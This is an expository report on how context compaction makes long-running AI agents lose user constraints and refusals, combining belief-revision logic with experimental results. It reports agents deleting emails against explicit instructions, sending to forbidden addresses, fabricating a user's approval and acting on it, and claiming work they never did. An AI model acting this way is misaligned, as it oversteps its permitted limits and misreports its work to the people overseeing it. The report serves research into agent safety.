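# Which commitments an agent must keep when it forgets part of its history

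## How a long-running agent forgets, and the logic used to describe it

An AI agent is a program that works on a task over many steps, using a language model to decide what to do and tools, such as a file reader or an email client, to do it. The model's context window is the most text it can read in one call, and a task that runs for hours produces more than fits. Developers therefore have the agent replace its earlier history with a shorter text, a step they call compaction, and continue from that.

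Much of what the shorter text leaves out is no longer needed, such as the listing of a folder that the agent looked through two hours ago. But other parts of the history still bind the agent, such as a user's instruction to email no clients before Friday, a colleague's denial of a request for access, or a test result showing that a file is corrupt. A *commitment* is anything in the history that affects which later answers or actions are correct. It may be a belief, a permission, a promise, a *constraint* or a *refusal*. A constraint is a standing instruction about how the agent may do a task. A refusal is a past decision not to do what someone asked, or a past denial of permission to the agent.

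Since the 1970s, logicians and philosophers have studied a related problem called belief revision. They try to work out which other beliefs a reasoner should drop, and which it should keep, when it has to give one up. Their answers are postulates, exact conditions that any reasonable way of giving up a belief must meet. Whether such conditions could also apply to compaction depends on what compaction does to an agent's history.

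### How compaction works

*Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) describes the main loop of Codex, OpenAI's open-source coding agent, and reports the same design in most of its popular rivals. The agent's working state starts as a system prompt (standing instructions) and descriptions of the available tools. Codex adds the user's message and sends the whole state to the model, which replies with text and sometimes with a request to run a tool. If there is a request, Codex runs the tool, appends the result to the state and calls the model again. If there isn't, it shows the reply to the user and waits. One message can set off dozens of these rounds, and each round lengthens the state, sometimes by an entire file or several pages of error output.

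Before each call, the program checks the length of the conversation. Compaction starts at a threshold somewhat below the context window, partly because in Codex the model that writes the summary must still be able to read the whole conversation, and partly because models reason worse as their input grows, which researchers call context rot. Anthropic's developer guide *Compaction* gives a default threshold of 150,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one).

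Once the state crosses the threshold, the program sends the history to the model with an instruction to summarise it. The summary replaces the history and the loop continues. Tirmazi and colleagues describe a case in which a user asks Codex to fix a type error in a Python file. The agent reads the file, patches line 42 and runs the tests, and the long test output pushes the state over the threshold. The model's summary then determines how much the agent retains of the decision about the fix, the details of the failing tests and the user's original request, any of which the next step might need.

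That choice depends a good deal on the instruction. Anthropic's default prompt tells the model to write down anything helpful, "including the state, next steps, learnings etc." It does not mention constraints or refusals. Developers can substitute their own prompt, and Anthropic's *Compaction overview* suggests doing so when the default summary drops something a later turn needs, though the developer must first find out what that is. Min and Chen (2026), in *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, collected 29 compaction prompts from widely used agent systems. In 21 of them, the developers ask for decisions or next steps. Some go further. For example, the summaries of OpenClaw, which Min and Chen study most closely, have a section for constraints and rules.

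Few systems discard everything, and some drop the oldest messages instead of summarising them. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, first tries simpler measures such as shrinking large tool outputs, and summarises only when those do not free enough room. Many set-ups leave the system prompt alone and keep the last few turns word for word. The commitments most at risk are therefore those that arose in the middle, such as an instruction the user gave in passing an hour ago or the denial of a request. Developers cannot always check whether these commitments survived, because OpenAI's API, for example, returns the compacted history as an encrypted item that people are not meant to read, sometimes alongside messages kept from the old context window.

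### Summaries of summaries

A long task crosses the threshold more than once. Min and Chen write the process as

M_t = C(P, M_{t−1}, H_t, R_t)

where M_t is the summary written at the t-th compaction, C is the model that writes it, P is the fixed prompt, H_t is the history since the previous compaction and R_t is the most recent exchange, which stays as it is. What matters here is the second term. The new summary comes from the old summary, and the history behind the old summary plays no further part. If a user's instruction is missing from M_3, it can get into M_4 only by turning up again somewhere in the text that the model reads at that point, for instance because the user repeats it.

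An agent with a fixed budget for its record will eventually lose some of its history. *You don't need long context* (2026) illustrates this with an agent that records coin tosses. Even with well-written summaries, a record of bounded length cannot hold an unbounded series of outcomes, so eventually someone will ask for a toss that is no longer there. Codex shows users a warning that "long threads and multiple compactions can cause the model to be less accurate". Constraints can be lost too. In an example from *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026), the summary left out a user's constraint, and the agent then deleted ten emails without approval.

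Compaction can add commitments that nobody made, as well as drop real ones. Because the prompts ask for next steps, the model that writes the summary has to infer some, and it lists them alongside facts that the agent observed. Min and Chen describe a user who wants to answer a friend's text message with movie titles, "as per their request". The summary turned this into an instruction to send the comma-separated movie list. After compaction, the agent could not tell that this instruction was the summariser's guess, and it sent every title it had found, including ones the friend had not asked for. Min and Chen estimate that up to two thirds of the open to-do items in OpenClaw's summaries come from neither the agent's observations nor the previous summary.

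### Why a stored transcript does not help by itself

An agent can forget part of its history even when the complete transcript is saved on disk, as it often is. The model acts on the text in the current call, which does not include that transcript.

Deployed agents carry the last summary forward because rereading the full transcript for every query is expensive and slow. Tirmazi and colleagues calculate the cost for a session of 800,000 tokens, using the prices of Claude Fable 5, one of Anthropic's models. Reading the history costs $8 and writing a fresh summary of 100,000 tokens costs $5, so each user query costs $13 before the agent does any other work. At about 65 tokens a second, writing the summary alone takes some 26 minutes. Caching can lower the price of reading but not of writing, and both grow with the session. *What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026) makes the more general point that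 retrieval is the bottleneck when an agent can read only a few thousand tokens of an unlimited store.

Some agents can look up parts of their history as needed, which works when something prompts the search. *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026) follows coding agents after compaction. One noted that an earlier investigation "has been compacted", guessed at its conclusion, and acted on the guess without trying to recall the original. Another searched and recovered its old file reads, but not the conclusions it had drawn from them. It declared that it now had the complete context and built a keyboard shortcut, which was the wrong thing to build. A forgotten constraint is a harder case because both of these agents knew there was something to remember, whereas an agent whose summary contains no trace of "ask me before sending" has no particular reason to look for it.

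Developers have tried to get around this by saving material before compaction and by making it recoverable afterward. Inspect, the model-testing software from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), has an option that warns the model to save content to a separate memory before compaction. *Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents* (Yang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) describes RECAP, a system that keeps the full archive and selects from it again whenever the user makes a new request, so that material omitted last time can return. RECAP always includes every message from the user, even if those alone exceed the budget. But a denial that reached the agent as tool output may be left out for lack of space, and the selection stays fixed until the user's next request, however many steps the agent takes in between.

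RECAP can wait for the request because it keeps the archive accessible. Ordinary compaction selects what to keep before the request that depends on it arrives. Someone must therefore specify in advance what cannot be discarded, and a theory of giving up beliefs looks useful for this.

### Sentences, worlds and belief sets

Belief revision theorists represent what a reasoner believes as a set of sentences, which are statements that are either true or false. Lowercase letters stand for basic sentences, and the signs ¬ (not), ∧ (and), ∨ (or) and → (if … then) build longer ones from them. The consequences of a set A, written Cn(A), are all the sentences that must be true if everything in A is true. Every sentence in A is a consequence of A, and drawing consequences from Cn(A) yields nothing new. Adding sentences to A never removes a consequence, so a shortened memory never supports a conclusion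 that the longer one did not. Agents that lose a line of memory still start doing new things, because they tend to do anything that isn't forbidden.

A possible world makes each basic sentence either true or false, so three basic sentences give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 worlds. A set of sentences rules out every world in which one of its members is false, and a sentence follows from the set exactly when it is true in all the remaining worlds. When an agent gives up a belief, some of the worlds that were ruled out become possible again.

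A set K is a *belief set* when it contains everything that follows from it, that is, when K = Cn(K). Such sets are very large and full of trivial consequences. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) points out, anyone whose belief set contains "Shakespeare wrote Hamlet" also has "either Shakespeare or Dickens wrote Hamlet" in it. No human or machine has actually had all these thoughts. The philosopher Isaac Levi's answer, from 1991, is that a belief set contains what someone is *committed* to believe, which is more than what they do believe. People who accept some premises are answerable for what follows from them, even if they never work it out. This is a useful way to think about an agent's memory. If the lines in a summary jointly imply that an email must not go out, the agent is committed to not sending it, whether or not the summary includes the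 words "do not send".

A *belief base* is a set of sentences that someone has explicitly stored, without their consequences. An agent's summary is much closer to a belief base. The difference matters because two bases with the same consequences can lead to different beliefs after the same new information arrives. In the encyclopedia's example, p is "the Liberal Party will support the steel subsidy" and q is "Ms. Smith, a Liberal MP, will vote for it". Abe stores p and q, while Bob stores p and "p if and only if q", so they believe the same things. Then both learn that the party will not support the subsidy. Abe still expects Ms. Smith to vote for it because he stored q separately, but Bob now expects her to vote against it.

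Belief revision theorists distinguish three kinds of change to a belief set K:

- Expansion, K + p, adds the sentence p and all that follows from it, and removes nothing: K + p = Cn(K ∪ {p}).
- Contraction, K ÷ p, gives up p, and whatever else must go so that p no longer follows.
- Revision, K ∗ p, adds p and removes as much as it takes to keep the result consistent.

Compaction as it stands doesn't fit any of these three operations, because each starts from a particular sentence p that somebody wants to add or remove, while compaction is prompted by a lack of room and no one specifies what to remove. The closest description is probably a contraction by many sentences at once, none of them individually chosen, with some unrequested expansion if the summariser adds guesses. Anyone who wants to apply the theory has to specify which sentences should be removed.

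### A theory that began with legal codes

The standard theory, AGM, dates from 1985 and is named after the initials of its inventors, Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson. Gärdenfors came to it from the study of conditional sentences. Alchourrón and Makinson had been writing about what happens to a legal code when the authorities strike out one of its rules, which lawyers call derogation and which is closer to the subject of this report. *Normative Change* (Maranhão, Casini and colleagues, 2022) describes the AGM approach as the first formal model of changes to norms, so applying it to an agent's standing instructions is more natural than the word "belief" suggests.

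A regulation with two rules illustrates the legal problem. One rule makes Brasilia the capital of Brazil, and the other requires the federal administration to sit in the capital. The legislature then enacts a rule that the administration must sit in Rio de Janeiro. This is consistent with each old rule alone, but together the old rules imply that the administration must sit in Brasilia. The legislature can't simply repeal that implication, because it was never enacted as a separate rule, so at least one of the two old rules has to go. The new code could therefore contain the Rio rule with the first old rule, the Rio rule with the second, or the Rio rule alone.

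Logic alone does not determine which of the three to choose. The choice also requires a preference, which the AGM theory assumes is given. *From Doyle to AGM* (Almeida and Casals, 2026) lists this among the gaps between the theory and working agents, since the theory offers little guidance on how to get preferences from users, data or experts.

### The contract and the lawyer

A small example is enough to show most of this at work. A user asks an office assistant, an agent with access to email, to send a contract to a lawyer. Earlier in the session the user said that nothing may go to an outside address without approval. The assistant has looked up the lawyer's address and found that it lies outside the firm. The user has not approved the contract yet. Three basic sentences cover the situation:

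- e: the address is external
- a: the user has approved
- m: sending is permitted

The user's instruction becomes the rule r, (e ∧ ¬a) → ¬m, which means that if the address is external (e) and the user has not approved (¬a), sending is not permitted (¬m). The assistant's memory is the belief base {e, ¬a, r}. Together, these beliefs entail ¬m, so the assistant must not send the contract. In Levi's sense, the assistant is committed to ¬m even though ¬m is not stored in its memory.

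Writing r as a sentence is a simplification, because an instruction such as "Ask me first" is neither true nor false. Makinson and van der Torre (2003), in *What is Input/Output Logic?*, develop a logic for conditional norms to avoid assuming that directives are true or false. Here r can stand for the claim that an instruction like this is in force, which is either true or false.

The three basic sentences give eight possible worlds:

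| World | e | a | m | What in memory rules it out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | true | true | ¬a |
| 2 | true | true | false | ¬a |
| 3 | true | false | true | r |
| 4 | true | false | false | nothing |
| 5 | false | true | true | e and ¬a |
| 6 | false | true | false | e and ¬a |
| 7 | false | false | true | e |
| 8 | false | false | false | e |

Only world 4 is left, with e true, a false and m false. Suppose that compaction drops r as a detail of office procedure. World 3, in which sending is permitted, becomes possible again. The memory then implies neither ¬m nor m, but an assistant with orders to send a contract is unlikely to stop and check whether it may. Dropping ¬a would bring back worlds 1 and 2, and dropping e would bring back 7 and 8, so in either case the memory would also no longer imply ¬m. The constraint therefore depends on all three lines, including the seemingly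 unimportant one about the lawyer's address.

A summariser might instead keep the conclusion and drop the rule, leaving {e, ¬a, ¬m}: the address is external, the user has not approved, and the assistant must not send. By the test of possible worlds this summary is faithful, since world 4 is again the only one left. But it has the same problem as the Abe and Bob example. When the user approves, an assistant that still has r gives up ¬a, and with it the reason for ¬m, so the prohibition lapses as the user intended (a positive permission to send would need one more rule). An assistant with the shorter summary also gives up ¬a, but it keeps ¬m and has no record of when the prohibition should end.

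This raises the question of whether compaction must preserve the prohibition, the rule behind it, the facts that trigger the rule, or some record of what would lift the prohibition. It also raises the question of whether postulates can express that requirement. The candidates are the recovery postulate, entrenchment, and variable forgetting. Under the recovery postulate, removing a sentence and adding it back restores every original belief. Entrenchment ranks beliefs by how reluctantly a reasoner gives them up. Variable forgetting removes a term from the vocabulary and keeps every consequence that can be stated in the remaining terms.

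## What current agents lose when their history is summarised

In February 2026, Summer Yue, Meta's director of AI alignment, asked an OpenClaw agent to go through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. She added, "don't action until I tell you to". The same arrangement had worked well on a small test inbox, but on her real one the agent started deleting emails. Yue sent several messages from her phone telling it to stop, but they had no effect, and she had to run to the computer that hosted it. *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent*, an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, reports that the agent deleted hundreds of emails.

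Yue, quoted by the blogger Willison (2026), says that the real inbox was too big and triggered compaction, and that "During the compaction, it lost my original instruction". This explanation is plausible, but it is Yue's own account, not the finding of a published investigation.

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues tested whether compaction can have this effect. They filled a mailbox with 460 emails and asked an agent to suggest deletions, again telling it not to act until told. The agent ran on gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download. It had a working delete tool, so only the instruction prevented it from deleting emails. When the history passed 100,000 tokens, the same model summarised it using OpenClaw's prompt. The researchers collected 20 of these summaries and continued from each one five times, for a total of 100 sessions. In these sessions they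 sent messages such as "Keep going", which did not authorise anything.

The agent deleted nothing before compaction. Afterwards it deleted emails in 30 of the 100 sessions, and in 28 of those 30 the summary had omitted the instruction. The instruction was missing in 75 sessions overall, and in 47 of them the agent deleted no emails.

Having the instruction in view did not always prevent a deletion either. The researchers reran the 100 sessions from the same summaries, repeating the instruction in the first message after compaction. The agent still deleted emails in 13 of them. In one session it wrote something resembling a user's approval and then acted on it. In another it asked for confirmation and called the delete tool at the same time. An evaluation therefore has to measure *retention* (whether the compressed memory still contains a commitment) separately from *compliance* (whether the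 agent then acts in accordance with it). The percentages are rough because all 100 sessions go back to the same 20 summaries.

### How many constraints survive one summary

The inbox experiment covers one constraint and one model. To test more broadly, Wang and colleagues wrote 15 constraints, such as never opening files in a confidential folder or always giving measurements in metric units. They inserted each one into long histories of three kinds: sessions of a tool-using agent, research tasks and ordinary chats. They then shortened the histories with several compactors and had a language model judge whether the constraint was still there. A person checked 50 of these verdicts and agreed with all of them.

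On average, 17% of the constraints survived. This average includes two methods that do not write a summary at all (one keeps only the last five turns, the other deletes individual tokens), and both retained almost nothing. Without them the average is about 23%, and the spread is very wide:

| Summarising model and prompt | Agent sessions | Research tasks | Chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E4B, Anthropic prompt | 12.5% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
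| Qwen3-30B-A3B, Anthropic prompt | 2.1% | 1.1% | 3.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b, Anthropic prompt | 18.5% | 8.4% | 1.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b, OpenClaw's prompt | 36.3% | 19.6% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Anthropic prompt | 53.7% | 26.0% | 28.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, OpenClaw's prompt | 88.4% | 98.0% | 6.7% |

The histories were about 100,000 tokens long, or 220,000 for GPT-5.4-mini. The heading for constraints in OpenClaw's prompt helps a good deal in agent sessions and research tasks, but not in the chats, which Wang and colleagues made by joining more than a hundred separate conversations on similar topics. When they added a sentence to the Anthropic prompt asking for every lasting constraint from the user, retention on chats rose from 1% to 25% for gpt-oss-120b and from 3% to 38% for Qwen3. A separate program that only extracts constraints from the user's messages kept over 90%.

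Longer histories lose more, because the summary does not grow with them. In agent sessions of 10,000 tokens, retention reached about 90%, but it fell steadily as sessions grew to 100,000 tokens, while the summaries stayed at a few hundred tokens. Summaries also lose more of the constraints given early in a session. With OpenClaw's prompt, gpt-oss-120b kept 36% of the constraints from the first user message of an agent session, 57% from the middle and 80% from the last message before compaction. Wang and colleagues attribute this to distance from the instruction to summarise, which comes at the very end. Standing instructions are therefore more likely to be lost, because users often give them at the start. Calling a constraint important or repeating it improves retention somewhat, but most of the benefit of repetition comes from the first ten or so mentions.

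*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) reports a much higher figure from 44 recorded sessions of people doing real work with a coding agent. A language model extracted 269 constraints that the users had given before a compaction, then looked for each one in the next summary. It found 81% of them. The summaries dropped only 6% of feature requirements, which describe what to build, but 36% of instructions about how to work and 37% of exclusions, which cover what the agent must not do or touch. A second language model repeated the check and put the overall loss at 24.5% instead of 19%, with the same contrast between feature requirements and the other two groups.

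Part of the gap between 17% and 81% comes from what the researchers counted as a constraint. Wang and colleagues chose instructions that could disappear without changing the task. Over a third of the constraints in the coding sessions describe the product itself, which any decent summary of the task will mention. If one counts only exclusions and instructions about how to work, retention there falls to about 64%.

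The histories also differed. Wang and colleagues inserted a single sentence into a conversation about something else, and nobody referred to it again. In a real session the constraint is part of the work, so the user or the agent may mention it several times. Claude Code also wrote the coding-session summaries using whichever models its users had chosen, whereas most of the low figures in the table come from fairly small models that anyone can download.

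The compactor is probably the largest of these factors. Wang and colleagues also tested 126 constraints that occurred naturally in requests for software changes, using the histories of the agents that carried out the requests. Even with these, their best compactor kept only 28.6%, so natural constraints alone are not enough to produce a figure like 81%. However, most of the 126 came from passages with words such as "don't" or "never", and the summaries of real coding sessions lost prohibitions most often. Neither group ran the same summariser on both sets of constraints, so it is hard to conclude more.

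In the example of the contract and the lawyer, rule r is an exclusion because it forbids the agent from sending to an external address without approval. Even in the more favourable study, compaction lost more than a third of exclusions.

### From a missing rule to a forbidden action

*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) measured what agents do after compaction may have removed a rule from their history. In one of its nine tasks, which closely resembles the contract example, a company forbids email to outside addresses, and the user later asks the agent to send something to one. In every task, an early message states the rule, a long stretch of harmless work follows, and the software compacts the history. The agent then receives a request that it can fulfil only by breaking the rule. A program checks the agent's tool call, for example the recipient's address, so the result does not depend on anyone's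 judgement. Chen ran each task three times on each of seven models, which gives 27 runs per model and condition.

No model broke the rule when it was in the full history. After one compaction, the models broke it in 30% of runs. When Chen left the rule out from the beginning, the figure was 47%, so compaction undid roughly two thirds of the rule's effect. The rate after compaction varied greatly by model: 59% each for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5, 41% for GPT-5.4-mini, 30% for Qwen3.6-27B, 19% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 4% (one run out of 27) for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 0% for GLM-5.1.

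Whether the agents broke the rule depended mostly on whether the summary kept it. For five of the models, a language model judged whether each compacted history still contained the rule. The agents broke it in 0% of the 90 runs where it was still there and 38% of the 315 runs where it was missing. These totals include runs in which Chen had deliberately interfered with the summary. In a smaller set of 81 runs with ordinary compaction, where three language models voted on whether the rule had survived, the rates were 0% and 40%.

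Missing rules and violations could still occur together for another reason, for instance if certain tasks both produced poor summaries and tempted the agent more. Chen therefore edited the summaries directly, using GLM-5.1 as the agent. GLM-5.1 broke the rule in 60% of runs when the summary omitted it, and in none when the rule was put back into the same summary. It also never broke the rule when given a long history that nobody had compacted. This is good evidence that the missing rule causes the violations.

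Differences between the two experiments may explain why restating the instruction in the inbox experiment still left 13 sessions with deletions, despite the 0% in Chen's. Chen's agents had to make one tool call straight after reading the summary. The inbox agent ran on a different model and went on working through hundreds of emails, which gave it many more opportunities to go wrong.

Chen also exchanged summaries between models, so that one model wrote the summary and another acted on it. The table shows how often the agent broke one of five company rules, with 15 runs in each cell:

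| Model that wrote the summary | DeepSeek as agent | GLM as agent | Claude as agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

GLM almost never broke the rules when it worked from its own summaries, but it broke them in about half of the runs when it worked from the other two models' summaries. Chen concludes that the summariser drives the failure and the agent does not. The claim about the summariser is convincing, but ruling out the agent goes a bit far, because the rate of rule-breaking with DeepSeek's summaries still varied from 33% to 93% depending on which model acted on them. Developers can't rely on a cautious model to make up for a summary that has lost the rule.

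Compaction increased violations of company rules far more than violations of general safety norms. In the four tasks that involve general norms, such as not revealing someone's social security number, violations rose by 6 percentage points. In the five that involve rules specific to a company, such as a spending limit of $100 or a ban on emails in languages other than English, they rose by 50 points. Models have learned in training to refuse requests that violate general safety norms, but company rules appear only in the agent's context. A developer who tests compaction only with obviously dangerous requests may therefore miss this problem.

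These percentages don't predict how a particular product will behave, because they depend on the length of the summary and where the rule appears. Chen kept the summaries short on purpose, and cutting the limit from 300 words to 15 reduced the share of rules that survived from 88% to 23%. In a separate test on three models, compaction caused no additional violations when the rule was in the system prompt, which the software left unchanged. It raised the violation rate by 50 percentage points when the rule came from a user's message and by 33 when it came from a tool's output. Chen also found that outsiders can deliberately cause a rule to be lost, even with models that otherwise keep it.

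A summary can also make a forbidden action more likely by adding something. Chu (2026), in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, searched the summaries of two small models for permissions and restrictions that contradicted the record. Invented restrictions appeared in 1.2% of one model's summaries and 2.4% of the other's, and invented approvals in 0.1% and 1.3%. These are minimum figures, because Chu examined only summaries that an automatic filter had flagged. In one case, a colleague approved renaming a file and later withdrew the approval, but the summary recorded only a conditional approval. The agent renamed the file in two of four runs, and in none when Chu replaced the sentence recording this with filler. In the contract example, this would amount to writing a in place of ¬a, so the rule r would still be in memory but would no longer forbid anything.

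### Good scores on the task

Developers mostly judge compaction by whether the agent still completes its task, and by that standard it does well. Salle and colleagues ran coding agents on three sets of long tasks, such as reproducing a research paper's results or rebuilding a program from scratch, and started compaction at different points, from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. GPT-5.4 compacted about 15 times per run at the lowest setting and about twice at the highest, but its scores were similar. Claude Opus 4.6's scores were also similar across settings. Both models have context windows of around a million tokens. GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a smaller window, scored only 0.38 on reproducing papers at the lowest setting, compared with about 0.60 at 260,000 tokens and above.

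In *You don't need long context*, compaction improved some results. On Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks for coding agents, Claude Opus 4.5 scored higher with compaction at every setting tried, by up to 5.6 percentage points.

Salle and colleagues suggest an explanation. In these tests the goal stays fixed, no user intervenes, and the agent's progress is on disk, so an agent that has forgotten what it did can reread its files. It cannot recover a rule such as "do not use the internet" from them, because the code it has written looks the same with or without the rule. A summariser that focuses on what the agent needs to continue will keep the state of the work and omit the limits on it, which Salle and colleagues describe as needed "only to continue correctly".

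They also scored the runs a second way, giving zero to any run that broke a rule of the task. The number of compactions made almost no difference to the ordinary score. Under the stricter one, runs without compaction scored 0.03 below the average for their task, and runs with 32 or more compactions scored 0.28 below it. Longer runs contain more compactions and more opportunities to cheat, so this does not prove that compaction caused the lower scores. It does show that an ordinary score can stay level while agents break more rules.

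### Losses over repeated rounds

An agent asked to rebuild a program may not copy the original, may not use the internet and must write an original implementation. These three rules appear once, in the first message. Salle and colleagues used an automatic check to look for them in every summary. On average, the first summary was missing 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65, even though the prompt called for "constraints, or preferences that should persist". One of the researchers also checked 110 of these summaries by hand and, where the two checks differed, usually found more rules missing than the automatic check had. The true losses may therefore be slightly larger.

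These averages combine models that differ widely. Summaries by GPT-5.3-Codex omitted an average of 2.73 of the three rules and those by GPT-5.4 omitted 1.76, while those by Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.51 and never left out all three. The GPT models also compacted far more often, so they account for most of the later summaries. This probably makes the average decline look steeper than it is for any one model.

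If every round keeps a rule with probability q, independently of the other rounds, and nothing brings a lost rule back, the rule survives t rounds with probability q^t. The first summary kept about 69% of the rules, so less than 3% should remain after ten rounds. About 36% did, so the losses are not independent. Some models and runs lose the rules almost at once, while others keep them for a long time, and an agent may occasionally restate a rule itself.

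In other experiments the losses came faster. In *Facts as First-Class Objects*, Zahn and Chana (2026) put 20 project constraints, including a rule to deploy only to European servers, into a simulated 88-turn conversation. The share of constraints left was 91% after one round of compaction, 62% after two and 46% after three. The model kept working with full confidence and broke constraints it had lost. In Chen's tests, the share of runs with a violation rose from 0% without compaction to 78% after four rounds.

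*Delivery, Not Storage* (2026) gives an example of how a lost item can return, though it concerns facts rather than rules. An agent received ten facts once, at the start, and then went through 108 compactions. Of the resulting summaries, 106 contained none of the facts. The other two contained all ten, because a search the agent had run for a different purpose happened to bring up the passage with the facts. After one more round of summarising, the facts were gone again.

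### Violations with other causes

Compaction does not explain every broken rule. Salle and colleagues traced when agents first cheated in the program-rebuilding task. Of the 12 runs in which Claude Opus 4.6 broke a rule, 10 did so before any compaction, usually within the first 30 or so steps. By contrast, only 1 of the GPT models' 21 violating runs broke a rule before the first compaction, and 15 did so after a summary that had dropped the rule. But these models' summaries drop most rules at almost every round, so the order of events alone is weak evidence that losing the rule caused the violation.

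A better comparison is between rules the latest summary dropped and rules it kept. Agents broke the dropped rules in 0.6% of cases and the kept ones in 0.3%. In the real coding sessions, they broke 29% of the dropped constraints that became relevant again and 19% of the preserved ones. Both differences are in the expected direction, but either could easily be due to chance.

This is far from Chen's 0% and 38%, probably mainly because Chen always follows the compaction with a request that conflicts with the rule. In ordinary work such a request may never come, and half of the constraints dropped in the coding sessions did not come up again. Chen's figures are therefore closer to the risk when a rule matters, while those of Salle and colleagues are closer to how often forgetting a rule causes problems in practice. An agent that handles contracts every day will face many situations where a rule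 matters.

Models can miss a constraint in a long history even when nobody has summarised it. In one of Wang and colleagues' tests, the model chose the answer that respected the constraint 46% of the time when the constraint was absent from the history, 65% of the time when it was in a full agent session of 100,000 tokens, and 98% of the time when it came right after a summary. An uncompacted history is therefore not a perfect standard, and an agent with a short summary and a clearly visible rule may do better than one with its full history in view. Agents can also break a rule that is clearly visible. The agent in *Delivery, Not Storage* ran 260 shell commands, some of them to look for the ten facts it had lost, although its instructions repeated the ban on using the shell in every phase.

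Two models, GLM-5.1 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, broke almost no rules in Chen's main experiment, which shows that heavy losses are avoidable. But their results may not carry over to other software. When Chen used GLM-5.1 with the summarising component of LangMem, a widely available memory library, the model broke the rule in 14 of 20 runs.

### Newer models

Few results exist for the stronger models released since these experiments. The most recent come from *Wait...what was I doing?*, published in November 2026, and concern a decision rather than a constraint. In a real coding session, compaction occurred after an agent had chosen how to solve its task but before it had built anything. The researchers restarted the session from that point many times. With GPT-6.1 Terra and the software's default summary, the agent kept to its decision in 0 of 20 runs. With a method that keeps all of the user's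 messages and the agent's visible text word for word, it did so in 14 of 20.

The researchers could follow the reasons more closely in a smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B. It kept to the decision in all 15 runs without compaction and in 13 of 35 with the default summary. Every default summary turned a question the agent was still investigating into a negative finding. Some agents then treated the finding as their own, and one wrote that it had "confirmed earlier" something it had never established.

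These findings all come from a single session, so they cannot show how often newer models lose decisions, let alone constraints. In an earlier experiment by one of the same researchers, the word-for-word method retained more facts and commitments than the default summary, but much of that advantage disappeared with GPT-6.1 Sol, a more capable model. This may be because stronger models write better summaries, but a test of facts and decisions cannot show whether they also keep the exclusions that older models drop.

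## Listing what binds the agent before anything is removed

An ordinary compaction prompt has the model find what matters in the history and summarize it at the same time. Developers can separate these jobs by having a program list the commitments in the history before anyone decides what to shorten. An omitted rule is easier to notice in a list, which has a definite place for it, than in a summary that reads fluently without it.

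### What can bind an agent

The entries on such a list differ mostly in how much harm results from losing them. Losing a fact often does the least harm. If the assistant in the contract example forgets that the lawyer's address is external, it can look the address up again, provided something prompts it to. Losing a constraint does more harm because the assistant can't recover it from the inbox or the files, and the user may learn of the loss only after the assistant sends an email it should not have sent.

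Losing a permission is usually harmless because the agent asks again, but keeping one too long is more harmful. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works on agents with lasting memory, describes permissions that spread from one purpose to another and access tokens that still work after the user's consent has ended. With promises and plans, both losing them and keeping them too long can cause problems. An agent that forgets a promise leaves someone waiting, while one that forgets it has already fulfilled a promise may pay the same invoice twice.

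An agent that loses the record of a refusal treats a repeated request as new. Chen describes an assistant that declines to send a contract draft to an outside lawyer, then sends it when the same request arrives after compaction.

An agent that forgets the reason for a conclusion still has the conclusion, but can no longer tell when it stops being valid. *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (2026) describes how an agent whose records are all accurate can still publish something that no longer passes its checks, because the grounds for an old verdict have since failed elsewhere. Recording the grounds for each verdict made the agent nearly as safe as rechecking everything, with 37% fewer checks in the main setting. This worked only to the extent that the agent had recorded its reasons.

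### Side constraints

Of the items on this list, researchers have defined users' standing instructions most carefully. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang and colleagues define a *side constraint* as a user's requirement or preference that governs how a system carries out a task and continues to apply to later responses or actions in the session, until the user revises or revokes it or its scope ends. Removing a side constraint would leave the goal the same but change which behaviour is acceptable. If a user says "Email Sarah that I'll be late, and from now on show me drafts before sending", the goal is to tell Sarah, and the instruction about drafts is a side constraint.

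Wang and colleagues sort side constraints by what they bind:

- Action: what the system may do, such as drafting messages but leaving the user to send them.
- Information: what it may reveal or pass on, such as never writing the user's phone number into a file.
- Process: how it reaches an answer, such as always searching the web first.
- Preference: which of several equally good answers it picks, such as metric over imperial units.
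- Output: the form of the reply, such as bullet points only.

The rule about outside email is an action constraint. If the user also asked the assistant not to tell the lawyer what other firms charge, that would be an information constraint, which the assistant could break while still obeying the email rule.

Salle and colleagues used a stricter filter for their coding sessions. A constraint counted only if the user had stated it explicitly, it was specific enough to follow or violate, and the user had not withdrawn or replaced it. It also had to still apply to the current task, unless the user had made it global. The extracting model had to quote the user's exact words and leave out any rule that only the agent had stated. These requirements guard against invented constraints but also exclude the agent's own promises and refusals. Both definitions exclude a colleague's denial of access because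 it doesn't come from the user.

### A record for each commitment

A list of quotations is hard for a program to compare or check. Trukhina and Vashkelis (2026), in *Compress the Context, Keep the Commitments*, propose turning each commitment into a record with nine fields. The right-hand column shows how the user's rule about outside email might look:

| Field | What it holds | The user's rule |
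|---|---|---|
| Type | The kind of commitment, such as goal, constraint or decision | constraint |
| Subject | What the commitment is about | email to outside addresses |
| Predicate | The property or relation in question | allowed |
| Value | The setting of that property | false |
| Modality | How it binds: must, should, may, prefer, forbid, rejected | must |
| Scope | Where it applies | all email in this session |
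| Evidence | The message or passage it comes from | the user's first message |
| Confidence | How far to trust the extraction, from 0 to 1 | 0.95 |
| Risk | How much harm its loss could do | high |

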